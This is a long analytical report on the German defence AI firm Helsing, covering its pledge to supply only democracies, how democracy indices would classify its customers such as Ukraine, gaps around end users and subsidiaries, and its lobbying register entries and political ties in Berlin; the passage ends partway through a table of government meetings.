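# Helsing's pledge to sell defence AI only to democracies, and its Berlin lobbying

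## What Helsing promises and how it decides which countries are democracies

Helsing is a German defence company that makes AI software for armed forces and, increasingly, the drones and aircraft that run it. Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded it in Munich in 2021. A May 2025 investor memo by Contrary Research describes their earlier careers. Scherf had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and an adviser in the German defence ministry. Reil dropped out of a biology doctorate at Oxford to found NaturalMotion, which made animation software and later games, and sold it to the games company Zynga for $527 million. Köhler had worked on medical AI and came to think that spotting a drone in sensor data is much the same problem as spotting a tumour in a scan. Reil traces the idea for Helsing to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and, in his view, Western governments barely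 reacted.

Helsing at first sold software for analysis. Munich Startup's *Helsing*, a report on the company's first large funding round in 2021, describes software that reads camera images, radar and other sensor data to help officers judge a situation, and says the AI was not supposed to pick out targets itself. By 2024 the company was making weapons. That December it announced the HX-2, a loitering munition, or attack drone, which circles or searches over an area and then crashes into its target with a warhead. The HX-2 weighs about 12 kilograms and flies up to 100 kilometres. Its onboard computer can find and attack a target after jamming has cut the radio link, though Helsing says that a human stays in control of the critical decisions. An earlier attack drone, the HF-1, came out of work with a Ukrainian partner. An underwater surveillance glider followed in May 2025, and that September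 Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025) presented the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft 11 metres long. Grosswald reports that Grob, a Bavarian aircraft maker that Helsing has acquired, will build it, with a first flight planned for early 2027.

Helsing's funding has grown at a matching pace. The 2021 round raised €102.5 million, almost all of it from Spotify founder Daniel Ek, and valued the company at a little over €400 million. By July 2024 the valuation was €4.95 billion. On 13 July 2026 Helsing (2026) announced that it had raised another $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. Ruitenberg (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe's biggest defense-startup round*, gives a reported valuation of €12 billion for June 2025, which makes the rise a little under a third at the article's exchange rate. The investors named in Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence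 group at $18 billion* (2026) are all North American, but Helsing says it remains predominantly European-owned. The company had more than 900 staff in September 2025.

### The wording of the pledge

Helsing's published statements about its customers are weaker than what its founders have told reporters. The fullest is the ethics text on the company's website. In the March 2026 version, Helsing writes that it puts "particular emphasis on determining the democracies we work with". This wording assumes that its customers are democracies, but Helsing does not promise anywhere in the text to turn away those that are not.

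Helsing also says it has "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" to help it think about potential customer countries. "Quantitative" presumably refers to scores in a democracy index, which rates countries each year by how democratic they are, and "qualitative" to whatever a score misses. Guidelines that help a company think are much looser than a binding threshold, and Helsing publishes neither the guidelines nor a list of the countries that have passed. The company adds that many decisions are straightforward and that some need more context, but without the list an outsider cannot tell which countries fall into which group.

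In its firmest language, which comes last, Helsing says its internal ethics processes "must be transparent and standardised" and must provide accountability both at the time and afterwards. Because these processes are internal, an employee may be able to look up why the company accepted a given country in 2024, but a journalist or a member of parliament cannot. The rest of the passage is about technology rather than customers, in particular how fatigue, workload and screen design affect a person's ability to check what an AI system proposes.

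Helsing's website had the same ethics section, word for word, in September 2025, and Contrary Research had already quoted the sentences about customers in May 2025. Helsing did change the introduction above it. In the 2025 version, the company described itself as improving the military hardware that governments already own. By March 2026 it had added that it deploys its own hardware, which reflects its move into weapons. In its July 2026 funding announcement, Helsing is even vaguer about its customers, calling them a "growing number of partner nations".

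Helsing's pledge to sell only to democracies dates from at least 2021, when Munich Startup reported the claim and cited the company's website for its intention to support only the armed forces of liberal states. In a passage that Contrary Research reproduces, WIRED's 2023 profile *A Battlefield AI Company Says It's One of the Good Guys* attributes to Reil, a founder, a pledge never to sell to autocratic governments such as those of Russia and North Korea. This is the clearest form of the promise, but it is a reporter's paraphrase. Helsing's own descriptions of itself tend to say that it serves democracies without ruling out other customers. An early press statement, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Daniel Ek poured €100m into Helsing AI last year*, said the company was founded to provide "liberal democratic societies" with AI. On its home page in May 2025, Helsing (2025) offered its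 products "to democracies".

The newer texts also drop the word "liberal". This may only be a stylistic edit, but political scientists distinguish between democracies and liberal democracies. A country that holds real elections while its government pressures the courts and the press can count as a democracy but not a liberal one, and the newer wording would allow sales to it.

### How Helsing vets a country

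Helsing has never published its procedure for deciding which countries are democracies, so this outline relies on interviews and the Contrary Research memo. Reil discussed the procedure on the podcast 20VC in December 2024 (episode page: 20VC, *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder*, 2024). Video Highlight's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* is a machine-made summary of that conversation and is adequate for the gist but not for exact quotes.

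Helsing starts vetting a country by looking it up in the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company in the same group as *The Economist*. Reil gave North Korea and China as countries that Helsing would plainly refuse. For less obvious cases, the founders found the index too blunt. According to Contrary Research, it did not settle the grey zone between democracy and autocracy, or capture the moral standards that a country keeps to in a war. Those standards matter a great deal for an arms maker, since a state can run clean elections and still bomb civilians. Contrary Research writes that Helsing used the index "at first", which suggests that it moved on, but in Video Highlight's summary, Reil still treats it as a working tool in late 2024. Helsing probably still uses it as a first filter.

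Hard cases then go to company-wide ethics workshops, where employees debate particular countries and uses of the technology, including ones that have not yet come up. Helsing says these sessions strengthen its "ethics muscle", and Reil presents them as a way to bring in people with different politics. They have some value, if only because engineers who dislike a customer can say so early, and can leave. But Contrary Research describes employees as contributing to a decision and mentions no vote or veto. The founders make the decision and also stand to gain a lot from any sale, and the procedure as described gives nobody the job of refusing them.

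### From a score to a class

The EIU builds its index from 60 questions about each country, most of them scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The questions fall into five categories: elections and pluralism, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture, and civil liberties. The EIU converts each category's score to a scale from 0 to 10 and averages the five to get the country's overall score. It classes a country scoring above 8 as a "full democracy", above 6 and up to 8 as a "flawed democracy", above 4 and up to 6 as a "hybrid regime", and 4 or below as "authoritarian".

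A small difference in score can change how a country near a threshold is classified, as Romania's case shows. Romania scored 6.45 in the 2023 edition, which made it a flawed democracy. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, and in the 2024 edition its score fell to 5.99. That made Romania, a member of both the EU and NATO, a hybrid regime by a hundredth of a point. Half a point more on one of the twelve questions in the elections category would have raised that category's score by about 0.42 and the overall score by about 0.08, to 6.07, and Romania would have remained a flawed democracy.

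Helsing has not said where it draws the line. If it sold only to countries rated full democracies in the 2024 edition of the EIU's index, it would have had 25 possible customer countries. These would not have included the United States or France, where Helsing has an office and whose score had slipped to 7.99. If it accepted flawed democracies too, the number would have been 71. The choice of index also matters. On the data for 2024, the EIU called Hungary a flawed democracy, the American organisation Freedom House called it "partly free", and V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg, called it an electoral autocracy, meaning a state whose elections are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. Because Helsing names no index or cut-off, it can defend nearly any decision about a country like Hungary. It could also refuse a customer that scores well, and the founders' complaint about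 conduct in war suggests that they want that freedom.

### What Helsing leaves open

A country that is a democracy when it buys from Helsing may not remain one, since armies keep weapons for decades and a single election can bring in a very different government. Helsing has published no rule on whether it would then stop deliveries, withdraw software updates or only decline the next order. Contrary Research reports that in a March 2025 interview Reil called it a "real problem" for Helsing to do business with Germany if the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland came to power. Contrary Research sees a commercial danger here, because a government may hesitate to rely for its defence on a supplier that might one day disapprove of its voters' choice. The concern is reasonable, though Contrary has some interest in raising it because it has invested in Anduril, an American competitor of Helsing.

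The published text also leaves a gap on resale. It does not mention the end user, the armed force that finally operates a weapon, which may be neither the buyer nor the party that pays. Helsing's move into hardware has widened this gap, because a supplier can stop updating software that has ended up in the wrong hands, but attack drones work for whoever has them.

Helsing works with Saab, Rheinmetall, Kongsberg and Airbus, and puts its software into aircraft that other companies sell. If Saab sells a fighter with Helsing's AI on board, the customer could be Saab or the air force that flies it. The ethics text refers to customer countries, which most naturally means the air force, but Helsing has not publicly committed to that reading. It also has not named an outside auditor or any consequence for breaking its rule. A government that felt misled would have to rely on its contract, and a member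 of the public could only go to the press.

### What German export law already forbids

Reil argued on 20VC, according to Video Highlight's summary, that a defence company should not rely on static export laws alone. However, those laws are fairly strict, and much of what the pledge appears to rule out was illegal or close to it before Helsing existed.

Germany's constitution allows companies to make, transport or sell weapons of war only with the federal government's permission, and the War Weapons Control Act sets out how they get it. A drone with a warhead almost certainly needs a licence under that act. Military software on its own usually falls under the more general Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which also requires a licence. The government decides using political principles that it last revised in 2019. It does not normally restrict exports to EU and NATO members or to a few countries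 it treats as equivalent, such as Japan and Australia. For other countries, it is supposed to license weapons of war only in exceptional cases, where German foreign or security interests call for it, and to refuse any export where there is good reason to suspect the buyer will use the goods for repression.

German law covers several points that Helsing leaves open. The buyer must state the final destination and generally must ask the German government before passing weapons on. The government can revoke a war-weapons licence at any time. Anyone who exports such weapons without a licence faces one to five years in prison.

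Ruling out Russia, North Korea and China, the countries Reil likes to name, adds nothing to existing restrictions. All three are under arms embargoes that bind or guide Germany, and Helsing could not lawfully have armed Russia or North Korea. The pledge restricts Helsing more when the buyer is a rich autocracy on good terms with the West, because German law has no democracy test. In 2021 the government approved more than €4 billion of arms exports to Egypt, which the EIU classes as authoritarian. A company that kept to Reil's "never" would have given up sales to Egypt and the Gulf monarchies. It would also have to apply the rule to its operations in Britain and France, where other governments grant the licences and have sold freely to the Gulf.

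The pledge could add most to German law on sales within NATO, where the law is most relaxed and a private standard could be stricter. The EIU rates Turkey, a NATO member, as a hybrid regime, and raters disagree about Hungary. A company that meant to apply a stricter standard could give a definite answer about such countries. In 2023 WIRED asked the founders whether they would sell to Poland or Hungary, whose governments at the time had curbed the independence of judges, but the founders did not answer.

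## The customers and contracts tested against the pledge

Helsing publishes no customer list, so outsiders have to compile one from press releases, parliamentary papers and news reports. These sources show contracts with or for the governments of Germany, Ukraine and Sweden. Helsing is also active in Estonia, the United Kingdom, France and Australia, but its announcements there concern factories, cooperation and a company purchase, and name no government orders. The ratings in the table use 2024 data.

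| Country | What Helsing has supplied or announced | EIU | V-Dem | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | **Contracts:** Eurofighter software, through Saab (2025); HX-2 drones and mission software (2026) | Full democracy | Liberal democracy | Free |
| Ukraine | **Contract:** 4,000 attack drones (2024). **Announced order:** 6,000 HX-2 (2025) | Hybrid regime | Electoral autocracy | Partly free |
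| Sweden | **Contract:** test flights of an AI pilot (2025) | Full democracy | Liberal democracy | Free |
| Estonia | **Partnership and investment promise** (2024) | Full democracy | Liberal democracy | Free |
| United Kingdom | **Investment plan** (2024); factory in Plymouth (2025) | Full democracy | Liberal democracy | Free |
| France | **Memorandum** with a state-owned explosives maker (2026) | Flawed democracy | Liberal democracy | Free |
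| Australia | **Company purchase:** Blue Ocean, which makes underwater vehicles (2025) | Full democracy | Liberal democracy | Free |

Germany's purchases are the best documented. The Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of attack drones in February 2026, according to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). Germany has also bought software for uncrewed combat aircraft. Helsing delivered the first source code in November, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026).

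It is unclear whether Estonia is a Helsing customer. Contrary Research lists it as one, but the only detail it gives is Helsing's plan to invest €70 million in Baltic defence, which is not a sale. Helsing (2024) described its August 2024 agreement with the Estonian defence ministry as a joint statement on a "shared commitment" to developing AI. Neither source describes a purchase, though one may have followed.

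The British and French entries are similar. In December 2024 Helsing planned to spend £350 million in Britain, and a spokesperson quoted in Rozouvan's *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK* said the company hoped to make the HX-2 available to British forces. In France, Helsing says its work with the explosives maker Eurenco gives "French customers" a weapon they can buy. Großwald's *Helsing and Eurenco Develop a Sovereign Modular Explosive Warhead* notes that the agreement is a memorandum of understanding with no disclosed value. A satellite project with Norway's Kongsberg is also a partnership between companies.

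None of these six countries would be very hard to reconcile with the pledge, since even France only just misses the EIU's top class, but Ukraine is.

### Who ordered and paid for Ukraine's drones

Helsing has been active in Ukraine since 2022 and signed a memorandum on defence technology with the country in February 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *German company to manufacture 6,000 AI-powered drones for Ukraine*. The first known drone order came later that year, for 4,000 attack drones that Helsing would make with a Ukrainian partner.

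Members of the Bundestag from the Alternative für Deutschland asked the government how it had chosen Helsing to supply AI drones for Ukraine and whether it had held a tender. The defence ministry replied on 10 January 2025 that Germany was not the purchaser and that the contract was between Helsing and Ukraine (*Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine*, Bundestag Drucksache 20/14564, 2025). Germany paid through its *Ertüchtigungsinitiative*, a programme for equipping partner states, using money from the general section of the federal budget rather than the defence ministry's budget.

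For the purposes of the pledge, Ukraine is the customer as well as the end user, because it signed the contract. If the German ministry had signed instead, Helsing could have said that its customer was a full democracy and that Berlin was responsible for what happened to the drones afterwards. The ministry also said that Ukraine takes control of the drones at handover and is responsible for using them lawfully, including under the laws of war.

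The ministry refused to disclose the contract's total price because dividing it by 4,000 would reveal the price of one drone. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* cites a Ukrainian officer, Oleksandr Karpiuk, who put the price of an HF-1 at €16,700 and that of a similar drone at no more than €2,200. At that price, 4,000 HF-1s would cost about €67 million. The real total is uncertain, partly because the order covers two models. In a statement reported by the Kyiv Post, Helsing said that the contract had always provided for HF-1s first and the more advanced HX-2 later. About half the drones had arrived as HF-1s by November 2025, and the parties were converting the rest of the order to HX-2s. This may explain why a Helsing spokesperson described the first order as 4,000 HX-2s in Breaking Defense's *Ukraine orders 6,000 loitering munitions from Germany's Helsing*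 (2025).

It is less clear who is paying for the second order. On 13 February Helsing (2025) announced that it was producing 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine under what it called a new order. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that an unnamed international donor would pay and make its own announcement. The German defence ministry said at the time that it had not committed to the order, according to Thanh Hà's *Ukraine stops placing more German attack drones*, a summary of a Bloomberg report.

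Germany probably pays for the HX-2 drones now reaching Ukraine. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) says the German government funds them. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Germany will not order more until Ukraine shows interest.

However, deliveries of HX-2s do not prove that anyone has signed for the 6,000, because about 2,000 drones were still due under the first contract. In January Helsing (2026) said it was delivering "several hundred drones per month". At 400 a month, those 2,000 would take five months to deliver. The public evidence for the 4,000 is therefore firm, but it is much weaker for the 6,000. Ukraine is the end user of both.

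### Does Ukraine count as a democracy?

For 2024, the EIU gave Ukraine 4.90 out of 10, more than a point below the threshold for a flawed democracy. Freedom House gave it 51 out of 100 and rated it "partly free", and V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy. If Helsing relied only on the EIU's or V-Dem's classification, its pledge would bar it from selling to Ukraine.

The war explains some of this. Ukraine declared martial law on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, and Ukrainian law forbids national elections while martial law lasts. The country therefore did not hold the parliamentary election due in October 2023 or the presidential election due in March 2024. President Volodymyr Zelensky's five-year term would normally have ended in May 2024, months before Helsing's first drone contract. The constitution keeps a president in office until a successor takes over, and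 in February 2025 parliament voted to confirm Zelensky's authority on that basis.

The best defence of the sale starts with the conditions in which Ukraine postponed its election. Russia occupies about a fifth of the country, millions of voters have fled abroad, and a polling station is an easy target. Postponing an election in these conditions, under a law that predates the full-scale invasion, is quite different from cancelling a vote the government expects to lose. When Ukraine last elected a president, in 2019, the incumbent lost by about three to one and left office.

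But the war does not explain the whole rating. The EIU already called Ukraine a hybrid regime in its edition for 2021, with a score of 5.57, when Ukraine was still holding elections. To count Ukraine as a democracy, Helsing therefore has to disagree with the index's prewar rating too.

Being invaded does not make a country democratic. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait had an obvious right to defend itself, but its emir had dissolved the elected parliament four years earlier. A company could reasonably have wanted to arm Kuwait, but doing so would have broken a promise to supply only democracies. The argument from invasion works for Ukraine because it also had a freely elected government when Russia attacked.

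Ukraine's EU candidacy slightly strengthens the case for counting it as a democracy. The EU made it a candidate in June 2022 and opened accession talks two years later. Progress depends on judicial reform and action against corruption, and Bundesregierung (2026) describes a German programme, agreed that June, to help bring Ukrainian law into line with EU requirements. But candidacy mostly shows where a government says it is heading. Turkey has been a candidate since 1999, and the EIU rates it a hybrid regime too.

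Helsing has a stronger case when it claims to use judgement beyond an index, which its ethics text, *Dedication To Mission*, allows. Much of the context favours Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament stripped the two main anti-corruption agencies of their independence. Ukrainians protested in the streets despite the war, and parliament reversed the law within ten days. That is hard to imagine in most of the countries that V-Dem calls electoral autocracies.

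The founders also wanted to consider how a country behaves in war. On that criterion, Ukraine's record is flawed but far better than Russia's. UN monitors have recorded Ukrainian forces mistreating Russian prisoners, but they describe Russia's torture of Ukrainian prisoners as widespread and systematic.

A careful person could approve the sale on this evidence. The German government also decided to arm Ukraine, at far greater expense, and by June 2026 it had provided or set aside about €57.6 billion in military support. But Helsing, unlike the government, promised to arm only democracies, and it has published no assessment of Ukraine that would let others check its reasoning.

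The sale fits the pledge if the pledge means that Helsing supplies countries it judges, after considering their circumstances, to be democracies. It also fits the company's stated purpose of protecting open societies. It does not fit a rule based on an index score, and it fits poorly with the 2021 version of the pledge, which referred to liberal states. Reil's reported promise never to sell to autocratic governments is harder to apply. It would rule out Ukraine under V-Dem's label, but Reil was talking about governments such as those of Russia and North Korea, and few people would put Ukraine in that group.

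Once Helsing has accepted a country with a score of 4.90, it cannot cite a low score alone as its reason for refusing another.

Helsing would also have some influence if Ukraine became less democratic. DW found in 2026 that a front-line crew had a support chat with the manufacturer and expected its staff to visit. Helsing could withdraw this help if, for instance, the war ended and the government still refused to hold elections, but it has not said whether it would.

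### Software in aircraft that other companies export

Helsing's software could also reach undemocratic states inside other companies' products, most obviously the Eurofighter. Airbus' *Germany orders 20 new Eurofighters to strengthen air superiority* (2025) counts nine countries that have ordered the jet. The EIU classes four of them, Saudi Arabia, Oman, Kuwait and Qatar, as authoritarian. Turkey signed an order for 20 later in the month Airbus published that count.

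Helsing's contribution is Cirra, a program that identifies unfamiliar air-defence radars and tries to predict what they will do next. On 19 November Helsing (2025) announced a contract with Saab's German subsidiary, worth at least €100 million, to put Cirra into Arexis, a set of electronic-warfare sensors that Saab supplies to Airbus. Joint Forces News' *Saab Arexis EW Sensor Orders for German Eurofighters* (2025) puts the Saab order that includes Helsing's AI at about €258 million. Helsing therefore sells directly to a company, but the end user is the German air force.

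Arexis is an addition for German aircraft, not standard Eurofighter equipment. Helsing says that the German defence ministry chose the two companies in 2023 to equip 15 of its jets, which are later meant to share data with other German combat aircraft. Helsing names no export customer in the announcement. These accounts contain no evidence that Cirra is on a Saudi or Qatari jet, and the existing sales of Eurofighters to the Gulf do not breach Helsing's pledge.

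Helsing's pledge would be tested if Saab or Airbus offered the same equipment abroad. The German government might well license the export, since in January 2024 it dropped its objection to a British sale of more Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia. Helsing would then need a contractual right to refuse particular end users, and it did not say in its announcement whether it has one.

Parliament may not help much in finding out. In the January 2025 answer on the Ukrainian drones, the defence ministry also said it knew of no other use of Helsing's algorithms that concerned Germany, although it had already chosen Helsing for the Eurofighter. The answer was probably correct in the narrow sense that the software was not yet in service, but a reader could easily have concluded that no such project existed.

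A similar question applies to Saab's own fighter, the Gripen E. Helsing's AI pilot, Centaur, flew one over the Baltic Sea under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency, according to Helsing (2026). The encyclopedia article *Helsing (company)* dates the trial to May and June 2025 and says that Helsing's software has upgraded the Gripen's radar.

In August 2025 Thailand ordered Gripens of the same generation. The EIU called Thailand a flawed democracy for 2024, but Freedom House lowered it to "not free" after a court dissolved the largest party in parliament. Thailand could therefore pass or fail Helsing's vetting depending on the index. But the Swedish contract was for a trial, and in its account of the work Helsing does not say that Centaur will become part of the aircraft Saab sells or mention a foreign buyer. This evidence does not show that Thailand will receive Helsing's software.

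### Grob's older customers

Helsing's June 2025 agreement to buy Grob Aircraft raises a different problem, because Grob had customers long before Helsing existed. Many air forces fly Grob's training aircraft, including those of Egypt and Jordan, both of which the EIU classes as authoritarian.

Helsing did not make those sales, so it would be unfair to count them against its pledge. There is also no sign that the older trainers carry its software. But aircraft need parts and repairs for decades, and a manufacturer normally has to keep sending safety instructions to every operator of a certified aircraft. Few people would object to Grob warning an Egyptian pilot about a cracked part. Selling Egypt new trainers or a long maintenance contract would be much harder to reconcile with the pledge, because the income would now go to a Helsing subsidiary.

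Nothing Helsing has announced makes clear whether Grob has supplied parts or paid support to either air force since the takeover. The headlines in Helsing's *Latest News*, which run from September 2025 to June 2026, do not mention Grob's existing customers, and the ethics text does not mention subsidiaries. This is not evidence of a breach, but it leaves open whether the pledge applies to Grob. If it does, Grob would have to turn down new business from some of its old customers. Otherwise, the Helsing group can sell aircraft to governments that Helsing itself would refuse.

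## Helsing's lobbying and political connections in Berlin

Helsing depends on the German government more than on any other. The government buys its drones and software and has paid for thousands of drones for Ukraine, so the company has good reason to know ministers, officials and members of the Bundestag. Some of its lobbying is public, because most people who lobby parliament or the federal government have had to register since early 2022.

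Germany's lobbying register contained rather little information at first. A reform bill (Bundestag, 2023) removed the option of withholding financial figures and required lobbyists to name their main sources of income. Since March 2024, companies have had to declare how much they spend on lobbying, how many full-time posts they devote to it, who does the work, any federal post those people held in the previous five years, and any law the company wants to change. *Lobbyreport 2024* (2024), by the transparency campaign group LobbyControl, credits the government with tightening much of the register but calls the rules on conflicts of interest inside ministries inadequate.

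### What Helsing declares

| Financial year | Spending on lobbying | Full-time posts | Named lobbyists | Memberships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €150,001–160,000 | Not itemised | 2 | 6 |
| 2023 | €360,001–370,000 | 2.25 | 3 | 7 |
| 2024 | €520,001–530,000 | 2.3 | 4 | 8 |
| 2025 | €520,001–530,000 | 2.3 | 5 | 8 |

These figures come from dated copies of Helsing's register entries. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Helsing* (2023) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Helsing* (2024) cover the first two years. Helsing later opened a new entry for its German subsidiary. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Helsing Germany GmbH* (2025) gives the figures for 2024, and its *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Helsing Germany GmbH* (2026) gives those for 2025. Each copy lists names and memberships as of its own date, some months after the financial year ended.

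Helsing's lobbying spending more than tripled in two years and then levelled off. Staffing hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, yet spending per post rose from about €162,000 to about €228,000. Helsing must have paid its lobbyists much better or spent more on other things, such as offices and events. The five people it named in June 2026 are Charlotte Weil von der Ahe, Katharina Kriebel, Stefan Rausch, Jan Eichstedt and Matthias Enghuber. If they shared the 2.3 posts, each spent on average less than half a working week on lobbying.

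The parent company, Helsing SE, has its own entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags Helsing SE*, 2026). It declares at most €10,000 in lobbying spending for 2025 and a hundredth of a full-time post, or roughly two working days a year. The entry lists the founder Gundbert Scherf as a managing director but not as a lobbyist, although ministries name him more often than any other Helsing representative in their records of meetings.

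In September 2025 Helsing declared that it did all its lobbying itself, but by June 2026 it was also commissioning third parties, which it does not name. Its lobbying spending stayed in the same band for 2025, so the outside work either cost little or began in 2026, in which case the cost should appear in next year's figures.

An agency would have to disclose the connection in its own entry. In its guidance, the Bundestag (2023) tells lobbyists who work for others to identify each client, describe the task precisely and give the sum received. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Gauly Advisors GmbH* (2026), for example, lists 19 commissions for the consultancy, including one from the German arm of the Israeli arms maker Elbit, which paid Gauly between €50,001 and €100,000 in 2025. Helsing is not among Gauly's clients. Helsing's third party could instead be another company in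 its group, since the German subsidiary already lobbies for the parent for a declared fee of zero.

Helsing's own lobbying spending leaves out much of what its trade associations do for it. The company belongs to eight organisations. Three are the associations of the aerospace industry (BDLI), the security and defence industry (BDSV) and the digital industry (Bitkom). Four are closer to the armed forces, namely the Förderkreis Deutsches Heer, AFCEA Bonn, the Forum Luft und Raumfahrt and the Deutsche Gesellschaft für Wehrtechnik. The eighth is a think tank, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP). Associations lobby under their own names, and the BDSV has its own entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags Bundesverband der Deutschen Sicherheits- und Verteidigungsindustrie e.V*, 2026).

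Association membership can be worth more than the fee, because a member company can be heard at meetings with officials without its name appearing on any list. Steeg, writing for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an antimilitarist research group in Tübingen, notes that arms companies want their share of Germany's much larger defence budget and asks which channels of influence they need to use to win an order. Government records suggest that the associations are one such channel. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius held a round table in 2023 with the BDSV, the Förderkreis and the Gesellschaft für Wehrtechnik, among others, and several state secretaries have attended the Förderkreis's parliamentary evenings.

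Companies fill in the register themselves, and one of Helsing's figures has changed without explanation. In September 2025 it declared an EU grant of about €3.96 million for 2024, for work on common standards in air combat. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), dated 1 June, lists no public grants above €10,000 for 2024. Helsing had already declared the same sum for 2023, so it may have entered a multi-year grant twice and later corrected the mistake. In June 2026 it still described itself as an "AI and software company", long after it had begun to make attack drones.

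### Why lobbying for a purchase can stay out of sight

Helsing spends half a million euros a year on lobbying but has declared no specific legislative aims in any entry since the register began to ask for them. This is probably correct under the rules, because the category covers only attempts to change or introduce a law or regulation. The defence ministry needs no new law to buy a drone. It chooses a product, negotiates a contract and, if the price exceeds €25 million, asks the Bundestag's budget committee to approve it. A company can lobby at each of these steps without having a legislative aim to declare.

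In its register entry, Gauly declares a legislative aim for a client that wanted subsidies for rail charges in the 2025 budget, because the annual budget is a law. It declares none for its four defence clients. The gap comes from how the register works, and Helsing's use of it is not unusual. But it means the public can learn more about lobbying over medical cannabis, another of Gauly's subjects, than about lobbying over a large weapons order.

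Pflueger (2026), another IMI author, makes a related complaint about the vote on Germany's first attack drones. He argues that politicians hardly debated whether to buy this kind of weapon at all, while the public debate was about whether the drones worked. A bill would at least have had readings in the full chamber.

Helsing's declaration is harder to reconcile with its calls for faster procurement. In July 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to speed up military purchasing. If Helsing's lobbyists pressed officials or members of parliament for particular changes to that bill, they should have declared it. Perhaps they left lobbying on the bill to the associations, or argued for speed only in general terms, which would not have to be declared under the rules.

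### Former posts and useful contacts

The best-known connection is through Scherf, who advised the defence ministry from 2014 to 2016, when Ursula von der Leyen was minister, and then returned to McKinsey. Marischka, also of IMI, treats him as the model of a new type of arms entrepreneur. He writes that Scherf was responsible for building up the armed forces' new cyber branch, and discusses this work in the context of the "consultants affair", a scandal over how the ministry had awarded contracts to outside advisers. He calls Helsing's later rise rapid and "somewhat dubious".

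Marischka's account shows that Scherf knew the ministry from the inside, which must have helped a new company with no record of deliveries, but it doesn't show that anyone did him a favour. About five years passed between his departure and Helsing's founding, and by the time the company won its first large German order, Social Democrats had replaced von der Leyen's Christian Democrats at the top of the ministry. There was some continuity below the minister. Benedikt Zimmer, the state secretary who met Helsing at least twice, had held that rank since 2018, but Scherf had left by then.

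Tom Enders, who ran Airbus from 2012 to 2019, sits on Helsing's board. He became president of the DGAP, a think tank, in 2019, and Helsing had joined it as a member by September 2025. The connection matters because the DGAP also works closely with the German government. Answering questions from the Left party in 2023, the government said it was giving the DGAP €2.1 million that year, up from €876,000 in 2017, and that two diplomats had worked there as advisers. The Left doubted that a think tank with arms-industry money could advise the government independently. The government replied that it knew of no such money and that its own funding was not mainly for security advice. Helsing's membership fee is not public, and membership alone is weak evidence of influence over what the DGAP's researchers write.

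Weil von der Ahe, Helsing's director of communications and government affairs, was personal aide to Christian Lindner, then leader of the liberal FDP's parliamentary group, until May 2020. Lindner became finance minister at the end of 2021. The job ended before Helsing existed, and a former aide is not a minister's agent, but few start-ups employ someone who has worked so closely with a future finance minister. The job appeared in the register only briefly. It was missing from the 2023 entry and was gone again by September 2025, after the five-year limit had passed.

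Helsing's newest prominent recruit is Johannes Boie, a former editor-in-chief of the tabloid *Bild*, who became its chief marketing officer on 1 August 2025, according to Mitrov in *Former editor-in-chief of Bild Boie becomes CMO at Helsing*. Boie is not a registered lobbyist. He is more likely to help Helsing through his knowledge of how political news reaches a mass audience, which is useful to a company whose products had drawn bad press that spring.

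IMI also published a longer study of German defence start-ups, *Neue Waffen, neues Geld* (2025). It needs to be used carefully as evidence of influence, because its summary is an AI-generated press release. IMI labels it as such and warns that the quotations in it are not real and that some details are exaggerated.

Helsing gives a much milder account of its political work. It says it maintains a "dialogue" with parliament and government and takes part in public debate on security, in keeping with its mission of using AI to protect "our democracies". The pledge to serve democracies is thus part of how Helsing introduces itself to the politicians who may become its customers. Helsing benefits from the pledge in Berlin whether or not it ever has to turn down a sale, though this does not make the pledge insincere.

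### What Helsing's people ask for

Helsing's leaders have publicly asked for a "drone wall" along NATO's eastern border, more purchases from European companies, and faster procurement. All three would help Helsing. A drone wall would need very large numbers of attack drones, and a preference for European suppliers would hold back American competitors such as Anduril. Faster procurement favours companies with investors' money to spend and a product ready to sell.

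Many people without a stake in Helsing also support these policies. Finland, Norway, Poland and the Baltic states announced their own plan for a drone wall in May 2024, though mainly for surveillance. After Donald Trump's return to the White House, many European politicians wanted to depend less on American weapons. A government decision that matches Helsing's wishes is therefore not necessarily a result of its lobbying.

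The SPARTA paper makes the broader case for European defence technology. Its authors include Enders, the Airbus chairman René Obermann, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, an investment firm with a stake in Helsing. Enders and zu Fürstenberg have a direct interest in the company's success, and Obermann chairs one of its industrial partners. The paper is worth reading for their experience, but it should not count as independent support for Helsing's position.

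### Meetings with the government

Germany publishes no running list of ministers' meetings with companies. Most of what is known about Helsing's meetings comes from three government answers to opposition parties: one to the Left in 2023, one to Sahra Wagenknecht's BSW (Bundesregierung, 2025), and one to the AfD (Bundesregierung, *Lobbyarbeit im Bundesministerium der Verteidigung*, 2025).

| Date | Government side | Occasion |
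|---|---|---|
| Undated, before autumn 2023 | State Secretary Zimmer (defence) | Talks with Helsing and Saab |
| 22 March 2024 | State Secretary Udo Philipp (economics) | Arms industry |
| 20 June 2024 | Philipp | Industry round table |
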